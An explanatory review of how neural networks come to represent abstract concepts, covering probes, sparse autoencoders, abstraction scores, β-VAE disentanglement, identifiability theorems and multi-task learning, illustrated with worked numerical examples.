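# Training neural networks to form abstract concepts: methods, training signals and obstacles

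## What would count as an abstract concept in a neural network?

An abstract concept in a neural network is, roughly, something inside the network that represents what many different inputs have in common, such as being square or being plural. Researchers have looked for such concepts since the 1980s. They want networks to have more and better ones, because a network that represents squareness itself can treat a new square like the squares it trained on. A modern network forms these concepts, or fails to, while it trains on some task; nobody writes them in by hand. Researchers have now proposed many ways to change the training so that concepts form more reliably, but the proposals are hard to compare, partly because different researchers mean different things by "concept".

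### How a network trains

A neural network passes its input, coded as a list of numbers, through a series of layers that each perform a fairly simple calculation. In the plainest design, each layer multiplies its list by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is to replace negative values with zero. The list of numbers at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Just as a list of two numbers gives a point on a sheet of paper, a list of several thousand gives a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, where distances and angles work the same way. Much of the research on concepts concerns where these points lie.

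Training adjusts the weights. A program runs some examples through the network and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are bad. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with the next examples, often millions of times.

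A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or word piece) that might come next. Its usual training signal is next-token prediction: the loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, give the example of a text that runs "... practice the following sun". Their base model puts about 32% on "safety" and 32% on "protection". The text has "safety", so the loss is $-\ln 0.32$, about 1.14. One step of training raises the model's score for "safety" and lowers its score for every other token in proportion to that token's probability. So the step pushes "protection" down much harder than it pushes a word that would make no sense there, precisely because the model had found "protection" likely. (Over a whole corpus this partly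 evens out, since other documents do have "sun protection".)

To find out what a representation encodes, researchers train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that predicts one chosen property from it, such as whether a verb is singular or plural. High accuracy shows that the information is available, but not that the network uses it, or even that the probe has found the part of the representation that encodes the property. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this second problem with a toy vocabulary in which "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Because each verb occurs in only one number, a probe could predict number from the part of the representation that encodes the verb, without using the part that encodes number.

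With a probe, someone has to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs no such choice. It is a second network that rewrites a representation $h$ as a much longer list $z$, mostly zeros, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the insides of networks, give the standard loss as the average of

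$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $D$ is the part that rebuilds. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises large or numerous entries in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the trade between them. Each entry of $z$ corresponds to a direction in the original space, and researchers look at the inputs that activate it and try to give it a name. They go to this trouble because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, still a hypothesis for large language models, is that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions.

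### Four meanings of "concept"

In work on images, a concept is often a factor of variation, one of the independent causes that generated the data. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use 3dshapes, a standard set of rendered images that vary in the object's shape, colour, size and orientation and in the colours of the floor and wall. The program that rendered the images defines these concepts, so they exist before any network does. A disentangled representation encodes each factor separately from the others. This definition of a concept is clear but hard to apply to text, because nobody has a list of the factors behind a newspaper article.

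Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, more often mean a direction in representation space. For example, the difference between the representations of "man" and "woman" is roughly parallel to the difference between those of "king" and "queen", and they call the shared direction the network's concept of gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from cases like this one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong version, in which every concept that a network uses is a direction, and a weak version, in which some are. Projecting a representation onto a concept's direction measures how much of the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the representation should change the output to match, though this doesn't always work. Guerner and colleagues could control whether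 two language models produced singular or plural verbs by moving along a single dimension, but had no such success with grammatical gender in French.

The strong version looks false. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week laid out in a circle and numbers in a spiral. It is hard to say what would refute the weak version, because a failure to find a direction may only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong concept. The best example is a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the experimenters instead probed for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly.

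For people who train language models, a concept can be a set of expressions with one meaning. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, use "mom", "mommy" and "mother". The attraction is that such a set can go straight into the loss. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) replaces the probability of the one observed word with the total probability of all its synonyms in that context:

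$$L = -\log \sum_{t \in T^*} p(t \mid S)$$

Here $S$ is the sentence and $T^*$ is the set of synonyms, including the observed word. If "safety" and "protection" count as one meaning, the loss in the sun example falls from 1.14 to $-\ln 0.64$, about 0.45, and a training step raises the probability of both words together. Iyer and colleagues use "synonym" loosely. They offer "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms of "cake", although these words fit many of the same sentences without meaning the same thing.

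A concept can also be a rule for sorting cases, which the learner works out from examples and then applies to new ones. The usual examples are "same" and "different". A learner that has the concept, rather than a memory of which training pairs matched, can apply it to two objects unlike any it has seen before. This definition doesn't restrict how the learner stores the rule, so the only evidence that it has the concept is its behaviour on new cases.

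Psychologists and philosophers have argued over the word "concept" for much longer and haven't settled it either. On the classical view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), a concept is a definition, so anything that is both unmarried and a man is a bachelor. Few other words have been successfully defined this way, and the view doesn't explain why people find an apple a more typical fruit than a plum and classify it faster. In prototype theory, an item belongs to a category if it shares enough features with a summary of that category. In exemplar theory, there is no summary, and people compare a new item with particular items they remember. Both theories rely on similarity, but similarity can't fully explain how people categorize, since even children hold that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Some philosophers conclude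 that people have several kinds of concept for one category, and a few conclude that psychology should stop using the word. Another dispute is whether concepts are mental representations, abilities or meanings. These options loosely match the machine-learning usage, where directions are representations, rules are abilities, and sets of synonyms come closest to meanings.

Because "concept" has several meanings, a training method can succeed on one and fail on another. A model that represents the days of the week as a circle could answer every question of the form "which day comes three days after Saturday?", and so have learned the rule, without having a single direction for "later in the week". A model that splits its probability between "safety" and "protection" treats the two as equivalent in its output, but its middle layers may not encode the idea in one place. So when a paper reports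 that a method improves "concepts", the reader has to check which kind. Zheng and Shani list related projects in which a "concept" is the representation of a whole sentence, a feature from a sparse autoencoder, or a learned code for a run of four tokens.

### The abstraction score

A measure of abstraction for concepts represented as directions comes from neuroscience. In an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Marcus Benna and colleagues described abstraction as finding a feature that a number of examples share, which allows generalisation to new examples. A group of neurons could do this by discarding all other information about the examples, but it could then represent only one such feature. Benna and colleagues showed how to build representations that hold several at once, and observed representations with the same geometry in the prefrontal cortex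 and hippocampus of monkeys performing a learning task.

Yang and colleagues study the same kind of geometry in artificial networks. They take two concepts with two values each, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue), and average the network's representations for each of the four combinations. The shape direction among red items, $u_{red}$, is the average red square minus the average red circle, and $u_{blue}$ is the same difference among blue items. The abstraction score for shape is the cosine of the angle between them:

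$$\alpha = \frac{u_{red} \cdot u_{blue}}{\|u_{red}\|\,\|u_{blue}\|}$$

In a representation with only two numbers, the red circle could be at (0,0), the red square at (2,0), the blue circle at (0,2) and the blue square at (2,2). The shape direction, from circle to square, is then (2,0) for both colors, so the score is 4/(2·2) = 1. If the blue square were at (0,4) instead, the blue shape direction would be (0,2). Its dot product with (2,0) is zero, so the score would be zero.

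A probe trained to classify shape on red items only learns to use the first coordinate, with the boundary halfway, at 1. In the original layout this also works for blue items, because the circle is at 0 and the square is at 2. After the move, both blue items have a first coordinate of 0, so the probe labels both as circles. Moving the boundary doesn't help, because the blue circle and blue square no longer differ in the only coordinate the probe uses.

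Yang and colleagues derive an approximate error rate for such a probe on blue items, once the boundary sits midway between the two blue averages. It is $\Phi(-\|u_{blue}\|\,\alpha / 2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the spread of individual blue items along the probe's direction. With $\sigma = 1$ and the red items where they were, a few layouts give:

| Blue circle | Blue square | Blue shape direction | Score | Error on blue items |
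|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | (2,2) | (2,0) | 1 | 16% |
| (0,2) | (0,4) | (0,2) | 0 | 50% |
| (2,2) | (0,2) | (−2,0) | −1 | 84% |
| (0,2) | (2,4) | (2,2) | 0.71 | 16% |

The last row shows that the score does not directly measure transfer. The score drops to 0.71, but the probe does as well as before because blue squares and circles are now further apart, which keeps their separation along the red direction unchanged. At a fixed distance, a lower score does mean more errors.

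The layout with score 0 has another property that is easy to miss. A single linear probe can still read shape from all four items, provided it trains on all four: take twice the first coordinate plus the second, and the circles come out at 0 and 2 while both squares come out at 4. An ordinary probing experiment, with red and blue items mixed in the training set, would report perfect accuracy on a representation in which shape isn't abstract at all. To detect the failure one has to train in one context and test in another. And the same four points are quite abstract for colour, whose score works out at 0.89, so a verdict of "abstract" belongs to a particular concept and a particular pair of contexts, never to a network as a whole. (The score also changes in the course of training, in a way that Yang and colleagues derive from the geometry of the inputs and the targets.)

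### What a training method might be for

People who want a network to form concepts may have different goals. Many want it to acquire a human concept, such as "toxic comment" or "malignant tumour", that it lacks or has only in part. Success is then easy to check with correctly labelled examples. Others want the network to encode more cleanly a concept it already has in some form. In the layout with score 0, for example, the network has all the information about shape but lacks a single direction that represents shape for both colours.

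The most ambitious aim is for the network to form a new concept that no person has supplied. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not humans have a natural description for it. They add that concepts without such a description remain underexplored. The usual tools match units to human concepts instead. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this, starting from a human concept and looking for a matching unit, or starting from a unit and looking for a human concept that describes it.

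All of these aims are hard to train for because training needs a target that a program can compute, and a concept isn't one. In next-token prediction, the target is the next word in the text, but no text comes with a list of the concepts a reader should form from it. A low loss also doesn't determine what the representation looks like. If every point in the layout with score 0 is moved sideways by three times its height, the shape directions become (2,0) and (6,2), and the score rises to 0.95. If the next layer is linear, it can undo this shift exactly, so the outputs and the task error stay the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family whose members differ in which representations count as the same. That choice matters here because the two layouts have the same task error but different abstraction scores. The score could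 be added to the loss, since a program can compute it, but the program would first need the shape and colour of every item. This might help a network encode shape more cleanly, but it wouldn't help it form a concept that nobody has named.

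## Can a network discover the factors behind its data without labels?

In the late 2010s, many researchers trained networks on images alone, without labels such as the shape and colour of every item. They expected the networks to recover the factors of variation, since those factors had produced the images. This mostly failed, for a reason that one can prove in a few lines. The proof also showed what this approach was missing, and most later methods supply some of it.

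### The variational autoencoder and its variants

The usual tool was the variational autoencoder (VAE). An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that turns an image into a short list of numbers, the code, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the image from the code. In a VAE the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each entry of the code. The program then draws the entry at random from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the decoder has to work with the result. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added a single number, $\beta$, to the standard loss:

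$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z$ is the code, and $q(z|x)$ is the distribution from which the program draws the code. The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder gives the real image a low probability. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q(z|x)$ is from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, in which every entry is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry adds $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$ to this term. An entry with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image adds nothing, but it also carries no information. To carry some, its mean has to vary from image to image or its spread has to shrink, and either change makes the term larger. For example, an entry with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ adds about 3.8. The weight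 $\beta$ sets how heavily the program is penalized for putting information in the code, and $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE.

Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a higher $\beta$, which penalises information in the code more heavily, would push the network towards the most efficient code, and that for images with independent causes this code would have one entry per cause. On photographs of celebrities, a model with $\beta = 250$ had separate entries for the direction of the face, the emotion and the hair style, while an ordinary VAE mixed the direction with emotion, glasses and gender. The reconstructions could get worse, because a heavier penalty leaves less detail in the code. The right $\beta$ also varied a lot, from 250 for the celebrities to 5 for rendered chairs, and choosing it required either looking at the pictures or using a score that depends on the true factors.

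*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) proposed a reason why this works. The random draws make the codes of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes mistakes one image for another. These mistakes add least to the reconstruction error when images with similar codes also look similar, so the code should vary smoothly with the image. The paper compared two models trained on pictures of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the position over four entries of the code, with sudden jumps, while the β-VAE used two entries and had no jumps.

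Smoothness doesn't determine which way the axes of the code point. To explain their direction, Burgess and colleagues pointed out that some factors matter more than others for reconstruction. If a shape is off by a few pixels, the picture is badly wrong, so position should be encoded more precisely than, say, rotation. The encoder sets one spread per entry, so it can give two factors different precision only if they are in different entries. In a test, Burgess and colleagues fed the true factors to a simplified model and slowly raised the amount of information it could pass on. At 3.1 nats (a unit of information), it reproduced only position. Scale had appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. This supports the claim that some factors matter more than others, though the model didn't need to discover the factors. Horizontal and vertical position also received equal shares of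 the information throughout, so the argument doesn't explain why the code would use horizontal and vertical axes rather than diagonal ones.

Several variants followed. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, show that the second term of the loss, averaged over all images, is the information that the code carries about the image plus the distance between the overall distribution of codes and $p(z)$. Penalising the information seems odd, because the code is supposed to carry it. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE therefore add a penalty only on statistical dependence between entries. The two versions of DIP-VAE push the correlations between entries towards zero. During training, AnnealedVAE raises the amount of information the code may carry, as Burgess and colleagues had proposed. All of these methods are based on the expectation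 that independent entries will match the factors behind the data.

### Why unlabelled data can't settle the code

That expectation is wrong in general. Suppose that pictures vary in size $s$ and brightness $t$, which are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Now define

$$a = \frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{s-t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$a$ and $b$ each have variance $\frac{1}{2}(1+1) = 1$. Their covariance is half the variance of $s$ minus half the variance of $t$, which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so $a$ and $b$ are again independent standard normal variables.

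A decoder that receives $a$ and $b$ can compute the size $s = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and the brightness $t = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ and draw the picture as before. It produces exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no number of pictures is enough to determine whether the underlying factors are size and brightness or $a$ and $b$. Yet the mixed code is as entangled as possible, since increasing only the size by 1 changes both $a$ and $b$ by 0.71.

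Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same is true beyond the normal distribution. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions mix all of the factors into every entry and leave the distribution unchanged. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, one can convert each into a normal variable, mix them as above, and convert the results back. A picture with the values 0.84 and 0.50 has normal scores of 1 and 0. Mixing these gives 0.71 for both entries, and converting back gives 0.76 for both. The new entries are still independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

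The result has a forerunner in statistics. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. If the mixing is linear, only normally distributed sources cause trouble. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that rotations of normal factors can't be told apart, while rotations of non-normal factors can. Two evenly spread factors, for instance, fill a square. After a rotation by 45 degrees they fill a diamond, in which one coordinate must be near zero whenever the other is at its extreme. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, and a program can detect this. But the stretching and squeezing described above isn't linear, and this check doesn't detect it. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, had already shown that there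 are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing can be any function. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction of codes that are completely entangled with each other.

The model lacks what statisticians call identifiability, meaning that the data and the assumptions allow more than one answer, even if one ignores harmless changes such as reordering the entries. Under the theorem, a network may still find the factors, but only with an inductive bias that suits the data. An inductive bias makes the learner prefer one of the solutions that fit equally well.

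### Twelve thousand models

The VAE variants might still have had a suitable bias by luck, so Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment. They trained six methods (β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE) on seven datasets, using six strengths of each method's extra penalty and 50 random seeds for each strength. (A seed is the number that determines the program's random choices, such as the initial weights.) This produced 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and a code of ten entries. The datasets were small images of sprites, cars, toys and simple 3D scenes, with known true factors. Three were versions of the sprites with random colours, noise, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes.

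On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. So even a user who knew the best method and strength would still have needed a way to recognise a good run.

Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to choose the regularization strength without labels. Values computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relation to disentanglement scores. The researchers also tried choosing the strength on a dataset with known factors and reusing it elsewhere. On a different dataset, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3% of trials, or 54.9% if the metric was also different. Chance would give about 50%. The figure reached 80.7% only with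 the same dataset and metric and a new seed, and in that case the user already has the labels.

Much as intended, stronger penalties generally made the random draws of the code less correlated. But researchers normally use the means as the representation, and these mostly became more correlated. DIP-VAE-I was an exception because it directly penalises correlations between the means.

Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentanglement made later learning more efficient. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from the codes, and compared accuracy after 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000. A disentangled code should need fewer examples, but higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably go with more efficient learning. This evidence is limited, because few of the models were well disentangled and predicting the factors is only one possible use for a code. *A Commentary on the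 Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) mentions later studies in which disentanglement was useful for fairness, for abstract visual reasoning and on data from real robots.

Computing any of these scores requires knowing the true factors. For the original β-VAE score, a simulator produces pairs of images that agree in one factor, such as scale, and differ at random in the others. The program averages the absolute differences between the two codes over a batch of pairs, and a linear classifier predicts from these averages which factor stayed fixed. This is easy with a good code, because the entry for the fixed factor hardly changes. Another score, the mutual information gap, compares the two entries that carry the most information about each factor. The gap is the difference between the two amounts, divided by the factor's total information.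 In the example above, $a$ and $b$ carry equal amounts of information about size, so the gap for size is zero, whereas for the code $(s, t)$ it is large.

Without the factors, a metric couldn't make this distinction, because the pictures and the distribution of the codes are the same for both codes. Anyone who can measure disentanglement in this way therefore has enough labels to train on. In the 2020 journal version of the study, which covers over 14,000 models and eight datasets, Locatello and colleagues also found systematic differences between the metrics.

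### What has to be known beforehand

After 2019 much of the research looked for extra knowledge that would restore identifiability. One kind is an auxiliary variable, an observation that comes with each example, such as a class label or the time of recording. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume that the factors are independent once the auxiliary variable is known. Suppose the pictures come from two cameras, and the variance of size is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, while brightness is distributed the same way for both. Size and brightness are still independent for each camera. But the covariance of $a$ and $b$ for the second camera is $\frac{1}{2}(4-1) = 1.5$, so the mixed code fails. It would have passed if both variances had risen to 4. The auxiliary variable therefore has to affect the factors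 in sufficiently different ways, and its value has to be known for each example. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) writes the independence condition as $p(s|u) = \prod_i p(s_i|u)$, where $u$ is the auxiliary variable. Time series are an important case.

Pairs of examples that differ in only a few factors also help distinguish the code $(s, t)$ from the mixed code. If two pictures differ only in size, one entry changes in $(s, t)$, but both change in the mixed code. A loss can therefore reward codes in which few entries change within a pair. This is a form of weak supervision, since someone has to know that most factors stayed the same but doesn't have to identify what changed or give its value. Each factor also has to change without the others in at least some pairs. If size and brightness always change together, a network can't learn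 from the pairs how to separate them. Neighbouring frames of a video are a natural source of such pairs. In text they are hard to make, because changing one aspect of a sentence usually changes others.

Causal representation learning drops the requirement that factors be independent. It assumes that they influence one another, like the joint angles and the hand position of a robot, and tries to recover both the factors and the influences. Most of the theorems in this field use interventions, that is, data from conditions in which something has changed the behaviour of one factor. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, list what the theorems for the general nonlinear case require:

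- each intervention affects exactly one factor and cuts it off from its usual causes;
- the interventions come in matched pairs on the same factor, and the two members of a pair differ enough;
- the samples are independent;
- the number of factors is known.

Someone may be able to arrange all of this in a laboratory, but it's much harder to see who would do so for photographs collected from the internet.

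To use a few labels, a person has to decide which factors exist and annotate some examples. The labels can be part of the training loss or be used only to choose among trained models, and the 12,000-model study had shown that this choice is a large part of the problem. Relying on labels means giving up on finding factors that nobody has thought of.

The remaining options are assumptions about how the factors produce the data. According to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), structural sparsity, meaning that each factor influences only some of the observed variables, is enough to exclude rotations, even for normally distributed factors. If size affected only one group of pixels and brightness only another, each entry of the mixed code would affect both groups, so a preference for fewer connections would exclude the mixed code. This approach requires knowing in advance that the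 true influences are this sparse.

A discrete code, in which each entry can take only a few values (as in the codebooks that some language models learn), excludes the continuous rotations but not every mixture. Suppose an item is a square or a circle and red or blue, with all four combinations equally common. One can identify the combination by shape and colour, or by shape and whether the item is in a "matching" group, say the red squares and the blue circles. The second description also consists of two independent, evenly split yes-or-no facts. Of the 24 ways to assign the four combinations to the four possible codes, eight only rename or reorder shape and colour, and the other 16 are mixtures that fit the data just as well. When neither split is even, most such mixtures make the entries dependent, so here too one has to know something about the frequencies.

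### Do real data have the right structure?

The theorem considers every function that could have produced the data, including very strange ones. Perhaps the real world uses only well-behaved ones, and a method could exploit this without any labels. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, defend this view. They propose that the effects of two different concepts on the data should be orthogonal: the change in the pixels when one factor increases slightly should be at right angles to the change when another does. In symbols, for a function $f$ that turns factors $z$ into data,

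$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

Suppose a small increase in size changes the picture by (3, 0) and a small increase in brightness changes it by (0, 1). These effects are orthogonal, as the assumption requires. The entries $a$ and $b$ of the mixed code have the effects $(3, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(3, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, whose dot product is 4, so the mixed code violates the assumption. If the effects of size and brightness had the same length, the dot product would be zero and the mixed code would satisfy the assumption too. This is why the theorem for independent factors, like the theory of linear ICA, allows at most one factor to be normally distributed.

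They also have a theorem for dependent factors. It replaces independence with the requirement that every combination of factor values can occur, even if some are rare. Their example is the position of a ball on a field. Horizontal and vertical coordinates have orthogonal effects, but so do distance and angle from a fixed point. On a rectangular field, though, the possible distances depend on the angle, whereas every horizontal position can occur with every vertical one. (Both theorems also need a technical condition on how the effects change when several factors vary at once.)

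Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the impossibility result. It seems to me to be consistent with that result, since Locatello and colleagues had said that an inductive bias is needed, and orthogonality is one.

 What remains open is whether the concepts that people care about do have orthogonal effects.

Their main experiment can't settle this, because they generated the data to satisfy the assumptions. They trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Without the orthogonality constraint, the models fitted the data but didn't recover the factors. With it, they often recovered them almost perfectly. A second experiment helps explain the earlier successes. In a VAE, the random noise in one entry of the code is independent of the noise in the others. If the noise in size and brightness has variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$, the noise in $a$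 and $b$ has covariance $\frac{1}{2}(\sigma_s^2 - \sigma_t^2)$, which the encoder can't produce unless the two variances are equal. The VAE was therefore already biased against some mixed codes. When Simon and colleagues replaced this noise with a more flexible kind, one common disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on images of simple 3D scenes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on sprites. This suggests that the early successes depended a good deal on the form of the noise, and that independence alone wouldn't have produced them.

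*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) relies on a different kind of regularity. It assumes that the factors are independent and not normally distributed, and that equal steps in factor space cause roughly equal changes in the data. An autoencoder that reconstructs perfectly and has a similarly regular decoder then recovers the factors up to a rotation and a small error, and linear ICA can find the rotation, as with the square and the diamond. The method is therefore to train a plain autoencoder and run ICA on its codes. Averaged over four datasets, it scored 0.65 for how far each entry of the code encodes a single factor, against 0.59 for β-VAE. On the one dataset of real photographs, of a robot arm, it scored 0.44, against 0.45 for β-VAE and 0.51 for β-TCVAE. Nelson and colleagues used labels to select the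 best models, so a user without labels might not reach these scores.

They then applied ICA to a large network for microscope images of cells, where differences between batches of experiments obscure the biology. Nobody has a list of true factors for such images, so they tested whether a classifier could detect that a gene had been altered in batches it hadn't trained on. For the gene MTOR, the classifier's score (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.663 to 0.705. Most of this gain came from a standard rescaling of the representation, which gave 0.690 by itself. A random rotation after the rescaling gave 0.679, so the axes that ICA finds seem to matter slightly.

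Nelson and colleagues distinguish between learning the same representation in every training run and learning the true factors. Two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, had representations that were similar up to a linear map. This is evidence of consistency but not of finding the true factors, since two runs can learn the same representation even if it mixes every concept together.

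The harshest test so far is *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025). Its benchmark uses a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizers in between. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the polarizers. The experimenters set all five, so they know the correct values. A network trained with labels can recover the factors from the pictures, which shows that the pictures contain the necessary information.

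Three methods from causal representation learning failed to recover the factors consistently. The first uses interventions, and its codes had an average correlation of 0.29 with the true factors. The correlation rose to 0.89 on pictures from a noise-free simulator of the same tunnel, so sensor noise probably caused the failure. The second method extracts what two kinds of measurement have in common. It recovered the colours but missed the polarizer angles, even when one of the measurements was practically the angle itself. The third receives a label at every time step naming the factor that the experimenters changed, yet it failed on both real and simulated data. Gamella and colleagues couldn't rule out that other architectures or more data would have helped the second and third methods.

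The tunnel is also a counterexample to the assumption that separate factors have orthogonal effects. A physicist would count the angles of its two polarizers as separate factors, but their effects on the picture are nearly parallel. The picture's brightness depends on the difference between the angles, so turning one polarizer forward changes most of the picture in almost the same way as turning the other back. Only reflections near the edge of the picture distinguish the two rotations.

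Acartürk and colleagues address such difficulties by dropping the requirements that each intervention affect a single factor and that it cut the factor off from its causes. In return, they give up on recovering every factor separately. Their theorem guarantees a block, which is a group of entries that contains all the information about the factors the interventions affected and none about the rest. This requires the block to include the direct causes of all its members, and the interventions to differ enough from each other to cover the whole block. In a simulated robot task that violated further assumptions, the method still retained significant information about the block. However, the factors within a block can remain as mixed as $a$ and $b$.

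## Which tasks lead a network to represent concepts abstractly?

Tasks can supply some of the knowledge that unlabelled data lack. If the correct answers to a task depend on size and brightness, each answer carries some information about both, even if neither is labelled. Since 2023, several groups have found that a network trained on enough such tasks tends to represent the shared factors abstractly, using the same direction for each factor in every context.

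This is an easier goal than disentanglement. The mixed code $(a, b)$ isn't disentangled, but a larger size always moves it in the same direction, whatever the brightness. The abstraction score for size is therefore 1, and a linear probe can read size just as well along the diagonal as along an axis. Only nonlinear mixing of the factors lowers the score.

### Many tasks that share a few factors

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, drew five random numbers for each item and treated them as its hidden factors. One network turned these numbers into a tangled input with nearly 200 dimensions. Probes trained on this input in one half of the factor space did much worse in the other half. A second network received the same input and learned several yes-or-no tasks at once, each of which split the factor space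 with a random flat boundary. If the only factors were size and brightness, for example, one task might be to decide whether size plus half the brightness is above zero. A typical label therefore depended on all the factors, and no label gave the value of any single factor.

Johnston and Fusi then trained a linear classifier on the last hidden layer to perform a new task, using items from one half of the factor space, and tested it on the other half. When the network had been trained on eight tasks, the classifier was more than 90% accurate. In a stricter test, they fitted a linear regression to predict a factor's value in one half and tested it on the other. With nine tasks, it explained over 80% of the variance. With only one task, the representation collapsed onto a line with a clump at each end and lost most other information.

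Johnston and Fusi attribute this to correlations between the answers to many such tasks, which all derive from the same five numbers. A hidden layer can lower the error on all the tasks by strengthening about five shared dimensions. If this is right, tasks with uncorrelated answers shouldn't have the same effect. To check, they cut each factor's range into two or three intervals and randomly assigned "yes" or "no" to each cell of the resulting grid. A network trained only on these grid tasks didn't recover the factors. But when the network also trained on 15 flat-boundary tasks, its representation stayed strongly abstract even with more than 45 grid tasks.

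The result also survived less convenient training. When each task applied only in part of the factor space, the network needed 14 tasks instead of eight to reach 90%, and when each example came with the answer to only one task, it needed 11. Reinforcement learning, in which the network receives only rewards, worked with about ten. On pictures of chairs and simple shapes, the classifier transferred well and the regression somewhat less well. (For the pictures, a network already trained to recognise objects did the first stage of processing.)

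### Why a yes-or-no answer can reveal a value

A network can learn how large something is from yes-or-no answers about whether it is above some boundary. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2025) attributes this to noise in the network's input. The paper's networks receive a stream of noisy, distorted measurements of an item and output, for each task, the probability that the answer is "yes".

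The right probabilities for two tasks can determine the best estimates of two factors, such as size and brightness. Suppose the average of the measurements has an error of about 0.1, and one task is to decide whether size is above zero. If the right probability is 84%, the best estimate of size is 0.1, because a normal variable has an 84% chance of exceeding the value one standard deviation below its mean. Suppose the other task is to decide whether size plus brightness is above zero. If the right probability is 50%, the best estimate of the sum is zero, so the best estimate of brightness is −0.1.

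Vafidis and colleagues prove that a network outputting the best possible probabilities must encode the best estimate of every factor. The proof assumes that the measurements are noisy, that there are at least as many tasks as factors, and that the task boundaries differ enough in direction to cover the whole space. For example, six tasks that all depend only on size would give no information about brightness. If the output function is S-shaped, as is common, a linear probe can recover a good approximation of the estimate. When there are many more tasks than factors, the network also represents the factors in directions at right angles to each other.

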